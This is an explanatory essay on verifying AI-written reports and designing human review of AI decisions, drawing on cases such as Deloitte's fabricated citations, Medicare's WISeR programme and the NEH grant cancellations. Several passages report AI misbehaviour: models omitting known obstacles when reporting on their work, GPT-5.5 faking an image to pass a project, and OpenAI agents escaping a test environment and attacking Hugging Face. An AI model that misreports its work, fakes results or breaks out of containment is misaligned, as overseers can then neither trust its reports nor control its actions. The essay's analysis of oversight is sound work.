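In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that it had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. The report reviewed the computer system that helps impose penalties on jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, some attributed to real scholars. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version with a disclosure that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee.

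The department said, as reassurance, that the recommendations had not changed. But if the recommendations stayed the same without these references, the references had never supported them, though a reader of the first version would have thought they did. Finding the fault required no special expertise, and looking up a dozen citations would probably have been enough. Yet the report went through both Deloitte and the department before an outsider found the fault.

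In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. Complex rules can take months or years to write and revise, but the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

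Employees objected that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, existing statutes and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. The document Gemini produced at the demonstration looked like a notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the actual regulatory text. One employee gathered that proofreading would become the staff's job. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, so it had fewer people who could recognise a bad draft.

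The time savings are the department's own estimates, and they cover the part of the work that AI speeds up most. If a draft contains 200 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to verify, checking it takes about 33 hours. An agency that counts only the 20 minutes of drafting will be tempted to skip that checking. A US rule normally still goes out for public comment, and courts can strike it down if the agency cannot show reasoned decision-making. But those checks come late and depend on outsiders with the time and money to use them.

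### A checking procedure

Suppose a consultant uses an LLM to write a report for a town that runs a little-used bus line. The report recommends replacing the line with minibuses that passengers book by phone, and it contains 200 factual claims. The town can check the report in four steps.

Before anyone opens the AI-written report, a transport officer spends an afternoon studying the passenger counts and the accounts. She writes down what she would do, which options she would compare and which figures would change her mind. If she read the recommendation first, she would be more likely to start from it and look for reasons to agree, an example of automation bias. Her note is useful even if it is wrong, because it shows her colleagues where her independent judgment differs from the report, and they can start their questions there.

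A colleague then opens each source, finds the relevant passage and checks that it supports the claim as worded. Haque and colleagues describe one AI report that said a British investigation into Amazon had closed in February 2024, although the government page it cited gave the closing date as 3 November. Another report they describe gave the correct price for a corporate takeover but cited a web page that had never existed. A true claim with a false source is still a defect, because a reader cannot tell it from a false claim without redoing the research.

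Next, someone recomputes the figures. One of the AI reports in the benchmark used an assumption of 8% annual revenue growth for a bank, but its table had revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion in seven years, which is growth of (250/128.7)^(1/7) − 1, or just under 10% a year. Haque and colleagues suspect that the agents research the sections of a report separately and never reconcile them. Someone with a spreadsheet can find such contradictions in minutes, so the town should require the consultant to hand over the working files with the report.

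Finally, the town checks a random sample of the remaining claims. The officer should number them and have a computer pick the sample. If she picks it herself, she will tend to choose claims that look odd, and an LLM's false claims often look ordinary.

### How many claims to check

If each of a report's 200 claims has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99^200, or 13%. The report therefore has an 87% chance of containing at least one false claim. Even with an error rate of 0.1% per claim, that chance would be 18%.

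Checking a small sample will not reliably find these errors. If two of the 200 claims are false and the officer checks 20 at random, she will miss both with a probability of (180/200) × (179/199), or 81%. For a single report, it is better to check all of the fifteen or so claims on which the recommendation depends, and use the sample to get a rough idea of how accurate the rest are.

Sampling is more useful for judging a supplier or an AI system over many reports. If 1% of its claims were false, the probability that 300 randomly chosen claims would all be correct is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if the overseer checks 300 and finds no error, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

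| Claims checked, no errors found | Error rate is probably below | Time at ten minutes a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

If the checkers find one false claim among the 300, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%. It also rises if they miss errors. If they catch only 80% of errors, the limit is 1.25% even when they find none in the 300 claims.

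Errors also tend to cluster. An LLM that reads the wrong year's accounts may get thirty figures wrong in one report and none in the next. The overseer therefore learns more from checking five claims in each of 60 reports than 150 claims in each of two. She needs a fresh sample whenever the supplier changes the model, and she should record how serious each error is, because a misspelt name and a wrong cost count equally in the error rate.

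### What accurate claims can leave out

Suppose every claim in the bus report passes. The line costs €2.1 million a year and carries 420,000 trips, or €5.00 a trip. The minibuses would cost €1.47 million and carry 350,000 trips, or €4.20 a trip. The report correctly concludes that minibuses would be 16% cheaper per trip. But it does not mention that one trip in six would be lost, that the lost passengers might mostly be old people who find it hard to book, or that the city could keep the bus and cut the service after nine in the evening. Checking a sample of the report's claims would not reveal these omissions, because the sample can only include claims that are in the report.

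Haque and colleagues found a similar gap in the investment reports. For one company, the professional analysts valued the stock at $175 a share if regulators damaged its search business and $266 if it kept its dominance. The AI report gave a single target of $210. An investor who read only that figure would not have learned how much the stock's value depended on the regulators.

Omissions can also conceal problems with the work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A client who wants to know about failed searches or missing data may have to check the agent's log.

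A court can overturn a regulation because the agency overlooked an option. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Transportation Department's road-safety agency, which had dropped a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. One reason was that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. A draft rule can fail for the same reason even if every document it cites is genuine.

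The officer's note is the town's main protection. If she had written "fewer evening buses" on her list, its absence from the report would stand out. The town can also ask the passengers, or ask a second person or a different LLM to make the best case against the recommendation. An LLM can be quite good at listing alternatives when asked, but a reader who already has a finished, well-written report seldom thinks to ask.

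### When AI checks or rewrites AI analysis

Checking takes so long that organisations will want AI to do it too. AI does this tolerably well for narrow questions, such as whether a cited page contains a certain number. Haque and colleagues used LLMs to verify thousands of claims this way. When they ran a similar check on the first firm's human-written reports, the LLM classed 4.7% of the claims as errors, but some of these were rounding or conflicts between sources. A person should therefore review a sample of the claims the AI checker flags and a sample of those it passes.

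AI is less dependable as a judge of overall quality. The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete freelance projects to a professional standard, and its researchers tried replacing their human evaluators with AI. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the AI judge ranked the models in the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice that it was flawed. AI judges also vary widely in how often they agree with human experts. In the JPMorgan benchmark, GPT-5 agreed with them on 80% of comparisons between reports, and Claude Sonnet 4 on only 31%.

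Analysis may also pass through several AI systems before a person reads it. For example, an agent might use a Seeking Alpha article in a research report, and a fund's LLM might then condense ten such reports into a page. Haque and colleagues class Seeking Alpha as a low-trust source, along with posts on X and some data sites. Low-trust sources made up 12% to 45% of the agents' citations in the first firm's format.

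Each rewrite can drop qualifications. If an LLM keeps 90% of them each time, 73% remain after three rewrites. "May rise if the merger goes through" can become "will rise". Repetition also makes an error look better supported. A later report could repeat any of the invented claims that the newspaper audit found, with a real, working citation. To guard against this, an analyst has to trace a figure back to whoever first measured or announced it. Three reports that took the same revenue figure from one article count as one source.

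## Designing human review that catches errors

Checking a long report can take days, but a town or ministry commissions only a few a year. Decisions about loans, benefits and medical treatment number in the thousands, and a reviewer may have a minute or two for each. Many organisations and laws rely on that reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes. But reviewers can also overturn correct outputs, so review sometimes adds more errors than it removes.

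### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is

*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

which adds the errors she missed to the errors she introduced. This is lower than *e* only if

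*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong. The reviewer catches 30% of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct outputs. She removes 60 of the 200 errors, but she also spoils 98 of the 9,800 correct decisions, so the total rises to 238. With the same reviewer, the result depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| AI error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
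|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 100 | 107 |

Her break-even point is an AI error rate of *f*/(*d* + *f*), or 3.2%. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn. To correct more errors than she introduces, she has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one at an error rate of 2%, and more than 999 times as likely at 0.1%.

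In practice *d* and *f* change as well. Improving a model tends to remove the obvious mistakes first, leaving the ones that are hard to see. People also look less carefully for things they rarely find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers who expect few errors probably overturn fewer correct outputs too, which helps. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger, so an organisation has to measure both again when it changes the model.

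The condition counts all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. In the earlier loan example, the bank earned €4,000 on each repaid loan and lost €28,000 on each default. Suppose the officer reviews 10,000 loans that the AI has approved, and 2% of them would default. With the same *d* and *f*, she blocks 60 bad loans, which saves €1.68 million, and 98 good ones, which costs €392,000. The bank makes more wrong decisions with her than without her, but is almost €1.3 million better off before paying her.

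*Counting the Bandages* (2026) takes the reviewer's time into account. In its experiment, an AI reviewer checked AI-drafted work against company accounts. Its instructions counted each look at a line of the accounts as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one look, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When it knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but not in the way the formula prescribes. Human reviewers may behave differently, though they face the same trade-off between time and missed errors.

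### Choosing which cases to review

An organisation can make human review more likely to remove more errors than it adds by sending reviewers the cases where the AI is most often wrong. Suppose the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions. It marks 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and 150 of these are wrong, an error rate of 15%. If a reviewer checks only these, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly changes about 1% of the correct decisions, she removes 45 errors and adds about 9, so the total falls to 164. She may catch more than 30%, because she has ten times as long for each case as she would if she reviewed all 10,000.

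The drawback is that nobody reviews the 50 cases the AI got wrong but was sure about. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did when staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, the figures were 21 and 27. Ordinary reviews still helped because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but anywhere staff review only flagged cases, they will miss the errors the AI fails to flag.

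### What experiments show about reviewers

Automation bias lowers *d*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

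We can apply the review condition to these results. The inexperienced readers had a *d* of about 20% and an *f* of about 20%, so they would improve only on an AI that was wrong at least half the time. The very experienced readers would improve on one that was wrong more than 28% of the time, just under the experiment's 30% error rate. No hospital would buy a system that was wrong this often. A real product would make fewer and perhaps subtler mistakes, and radiologists might trust it more or less than they trusted the AI in the experiment.

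A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before LLMs came into common use. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks and in tasks where the AI alone was more accurate than the people. When the people alone were more accurate, the combination tended to beat both.

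The same thing happened in an early trial with an LLM. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 physicians access to an LLM, while the others used only conventional resources. The physicians with the LLM scored a median of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* points out that the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher on the same cases than the physicians without it, yet the physicians who could use it gained almost nothing.

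Following an AI adviser closely can help physicians, but it is dangerous when the advice is bad. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, gave ChatGPT's recommendations to two groups of doctors who had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. One group got error-free advice on all six cases, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of them. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% and the second scored 14 percentage points lower. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points. The newsletter attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured the harm done by wrong advice rather than by AI.

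Expertise gives people some protection against AI errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the gain. Explaining the AI's output is a less reliable protection. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

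Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If each disagreement had led to a reversal, review would have helped only where the AI was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. But the experts revised their own ratings almost as often for correct outputs (17%) as for planted errors (21%). An overseer should therefore calculate *d* from what reviewers change, because noticing an error helps the person affected only if the reviewer acts on it.

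Reviewing an AI agent can mean judging dozens of steps as well as the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly broken, or wrong without causing an error message. Participants were often very confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others found evidence of it but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident but were no more accurate, so a staff survey would have made the display look successful.

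Unlike studies that find people copying AI output, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, provides good evidence against wholesale copying. A classifier trained to distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not performed little better than chance. The two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers did not plant errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial did not measure how many the doctors would have caught.

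Most of the other experiments have the opposite weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying mainly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Volunteers assessing six invented patients have no other patients waiting and no licence at risk. The experiments are good evidence that automation bias exists and that training does not remove it, but a hospital or bank cannot take its own values of *d* and *f* from them.

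### Does a human-review rule make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies from several countries and found that most of them assumed people could judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which the experiments suggest people mostly cannot do. The rules then give officials and the public a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a system that is too inaccurate or too controversial to run by itself, because a person will approve each output. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

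*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) supports part of this for agents. It argues that people have to supervise an agent while it works, because they cannot reliably catch its errors by looking at its outputs, and testers cannot list every sequence of actions in advance. Green's argument allows for this different kind of human oversight.

One reply to Green is that people see context the machine lacks. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the agents' errors. Those shares are low, but the errors the scientist caught often needed scientific judgment. For example, the scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one structure in the sample at the expense of another, and the agents then found the fault in how they were choosing where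 to measure. The agents were better at finding problems in code and logs. Review with a low *d* can therefore be worthwhile if it catches errors that nothing else would. However, the scientist could inspect the experiment, while many loan officers see only an AI-written summary.

Defenders of human review also say that it makes decisions legitimate. A patient who is refused an operation may reasonably want a person to have considered her case, and a doctor who signs carelessly can lose her licence. This defence only works if the doctor actually reviews the case. Green's worry applies most strongly here, because the signature reassures the patient just as much if the doctor never opened the file.

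Human review can also prevent rare disasters. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was very unlikely to begin with so few. One such override outweighs a very large number of mistaken ones. But Petrov had reason to think hard about the alarm because it made no sense. A clerk confirming her 150th refusal of the day is poorly placed to notice a serious error. Petrov's case is a good reason to keep someone with the knowledge and authority to intervene, but a weaker reason to require a signature on every case.

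Green is most persuasive about the burden of proof. An organisation that defends an AI system by pointing to its human reviewers makes a claim about *d* and *f*, and it can measure both.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight, applies to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risk and autonomy. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

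For the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not require a person to approve each output, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A bank could give its officers a clear screen, a course on automation bias and a button to reverse the result, and still have a *d* close to zero. The trained physicians in the 2025 trial also knew about automation bias. An effective regulator would interpret "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring test results.

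These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Like the GDPR, the credit rule covers only natural persons, so it would not protect a bakery that is a limited company.

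### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 or with disabilities, has run a large test of human sign-off since January 2026. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, doctors in six states need advance approval for 13 kinds of service to be sure that Medicare will pay. Six private companies use AI to assess the requests. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), had reasons to want closer checks. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that spending on one of the services, skin substitutes for wounds, had risen nearly 700% in two years.

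According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Approvals need no such review, and the agency wants as many as possible to be automatic. The review can therefore catch wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals. This is a sensible way to protect patients if the clinicians are free to disagree. The law firm Reed Smith noted that at a public session in July 2025, CMS officials did not explain how extensive the clinical review had to be.

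The contractors have a reason to prefer refusals. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, they earn a share of the spending they avert. They get nothing for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal, and they bear the cost of handling resubmissions. CMS also audits their decisions and cuts their pay if they are inaccurate or slow. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records by suing CMS and reports that they show low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%.

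An invented example shows why that may be too little. Suppose a contractor earns $300 for each refusal that stands and receives 800 requests that break the coverage rules. If it refuses only those, it earns $240,000. If it also refuses 200 valid requests and loses 10% of its pay for poor accuracy, it gets $270 for each refusal that stands. If 40 of the 200 are then overturned, 960 refusals stand and it earns $259,200. Doctors and patients would have to get at least 112 of the 200 overturned before the extra refusals stopped being profitable. This leaves out the cost of resubmissions and the risk that CMS ends the contract, which may well deter a company. The agency's own actuary had warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme.

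Two of the contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. By comparison, five large private insurers refused more than 10% of standard requests in most of their government-backed plans in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Medicare chose the 13 services because it suspected abuse, so a higher refusal rate is expected, though perhaps not one above 50%.

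The Texas figures are harder to interpret because two sources describe them differently. AASM, an association of sleep doctors, cites EFF's court complaint as saying that the contractor there first approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after human review. If so, people reversed 22 of every 38 refusals and were not just following the AI. But a legal briefing on Mondaq describes the same two numbers as approval rates among requests that the AI had refused. Neither account makes clear whether the clinicians who must sign refusals made the changes, or whether doctors had to resubmit first. An overseer would need separate figures for approvals at clinician review and approvals after resubmission, because having to resubmit makes patients wait longer.

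CMS did find faults. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters the agency sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. One contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and another had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the agency's guidance. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (Parker Poe, 2026) reports that CMS later made Virtix submit a corrective action plan because it had missed the 72-hour limit on decisions, not because of its denial patterns. A late decision is much easier to prove than a wrong denial, and the letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care.

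In its May 2026 decision *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded that the notice launching the WISeR programme was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect. Hanson quotes GAO's finding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI merely assists.

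Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months and use of the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The contractors are paid more when they refuse more care, whether or not it was necessary.

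### Testing a review process

An overseer can measure *d* directly by planting errors. She takes past cases with a known answer, attaches a wrong recommendation of a kind the AI produces, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In WISeR, CMS could send the clinicians requests that meet the coverage rules, each with a recommendation to refuse, and count how many they reverse. Someone has to intercept the planted cases before a letter goes out. Planted cases should also be rare, because reviewers who find a mistake in every tenth file will look harder than they normally do.

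If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the true *d* is probably between 22% and 40%. Measuring *f* takes many more cases, because it is usually small. If reviewers overturn 20 of 2,000 outputs known to be correct, *f* is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%. The overseer should also report each kind of error separately. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of the planted false positives but 40% of the false negatives, and people generally find omissions harder to notice.

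The time spent on each case is easy to collect from the system's logs. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account of its process, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. An average can hide rushed decisions, so it is better to look at the fastest tenth of decisions and at those made in the last hour of a shift.

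An override rate is of little use unless someone checks whether the overrides were correct. In the example with 10,000 cases, the reviewer overturns 158 outputs, or 1.6%, and 98 of those reversals are mistakes. A manager who thought 1.6% was too low and set a target of 5% would probably get more mistakes. A sudden drop in the rate after a new screen is introduced or the workload rises is still worth investigating, and so is a reviewer who never disagrees with the AI when her colleagues do on similar files.

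To find out which overrides were right, a second reviewer decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include cases where the first reviewer confirmed the AI's output, or the errors she missed will not show up. Two reviewers will not always agree, and a simple agreement rate overstates their consistency because it includes agreement by chance. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test results from an LLM application and agreed on 83.3%. But both used one verdict for most cases, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (83.3 − 74)/(100 − 74), or 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement that low, a third person has to settle the disputed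 cases, and some of them may have no clearly right answer. Any wrong answers that remain will make the estimates of *d* and *f* less reliable.

The overseer should ask what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI. If confirming takes one click and overturning takes a ten-minute form, a reviewer with a quota will confirm. She will also confirm if her manager questions every override that turns out badly but blames the software for the bad outputs she approves. The bank can require the same short written reason for both decisions, pay by the hour instead of by the case, and judge reviewers on the planted errors they catch and the correct outputs they leave alone. An employer who profits from one answer, as WISeR's contractors do, is harder to deal with. CMS could give the same sample of files to the contractors' clinicians and to clinicians it pays by the hour, and compare how many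 refusals each group signs.

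## Deciding who is responsible and giving people an appeal

Even good reviewers miss some errors. When a wrong decision gets through, someone has to answer for it, and the person it harms needs a way to get it changed. A US court faced both problems in May 2026, in a case about cancelled grants.

### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds historical research, museum exhibitions, translations and similar work. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 of its grantees received letters ending their grants, which were together worth over $100 million. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh ran the cancellation. They came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January, and neither had previous experience in government or in awarding grants. In *American Council of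 Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, US District Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what they did.

The president had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff had already rated how closely each grant awarded under President Biden related to DEI and similar subjects. Fox then gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that the staff had marked "not applicable" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he and Cavanaugh never opened the grant applications.

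Asking whether a project relates "at all" to something as broad as DEI makes a yes likely. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans after the Civil War. Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings in lists of grants to cancel, which included a column headed "DEI Rationale".

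NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the lists he received. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent the letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. The lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 from the Biden years were kept.

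In court, the government suggested that any discrimination in the sorting came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's "Yes". McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

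It is less clear how much ChatGPT changed. The judge found that DOGE had ended 1,057 grants because it linked them to DEI, but DOGE also cancelled about 400 others on the lists, so a "No" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. ChatGPT seems mainly to have supplied reasons for a result that DOGE already wanted. The case was also easier than many later ones will be. The question Fox asked was itself unlawful, so the judge did not have to decide who is responsible when a deployer asks a proper question and the AI gets it wrong.

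The court nearly missed ChatGPT's role. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none mentioned AI. In July 2025, working from that record, the judge thought the grantees were likely to succeed on their free-speech claim but not on their claim that DOGE had acted without authority. She later ordered a proper search, which turned up about 3,700 more documents, and the grantees won on both claims. Jordan Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, points out that the exchanges with ChatGPT were a kind of evidence of discriminatory motive that courts very rarely see. Overseers should require deployers to store prompts and outputs with each decision, because otherwise nobody may be able to prove what the AI was asked.

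The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the ruling makes the government withdraw the letters but does not order it to pay at once. Several scholars said they had taken leave from their jobs because the grant required it, and the judgment came thirteen months later, too late to restore that year.

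### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people for a result only if they could have foreseen and controlled it. The developer of a learning system does not write the rules it learns, and the deployer often does not know them. So if the system does something neither could have predicted, perhaps nobody deserves the blame. Suppose a bank's lending agent misreads a scanned lease and pays €50,000 to the wrong company. The developer had tested the model, the bank had tested the agent, and the branch staff had followed their instructions.

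Critics of this idea reply that the deployer is always responsible, because it chose to use the system, profits from it and could have kept the task in human hands. The law has long treated employers this way. If a delivery driver carelessly injures a cyclist while working, the employer normally has to pay damages, even if it trained the driver well. The deployer can also be responsible without foreseeing the particular mistake. A bank that hands 10,000 applications to an agent knows that the agent will get some wrong, just as it knows its staff would.

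The two sides are partly answering different questions. Matthias asked who deserves blame, while the rule about employers determines who pays, and a bank can owe compensation even if nobody there behaved badly. That rule closes the responsibility gap if only compensation matters. But damages come out of the company's funds, and when nobody is at fault for an error, there may also be nobody responsible for preventing it next time. Holding the deployer liable also doesn't settle how to divide the damages when one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third deployed it.

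A dispute about foreseeability is now before the courts in California. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". California's attorney general sued the company in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). According to JJ Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026), the state's complaint treats calling an agent "rogue" as a way to disclaim responsibility for preventable harm.

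Both descriptions of the attack could be true. Perhaps nobody directed the agents to Hugging Face, but anyone could have foreseen that they might break into something. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. The state is relying on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, which use different tests, but the same reasoning would help its case if it can prove what OpenAI knew.

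The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that when an automated system fails, blame will fall on the nearest human, whom she called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a human operator with little control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off during automated driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

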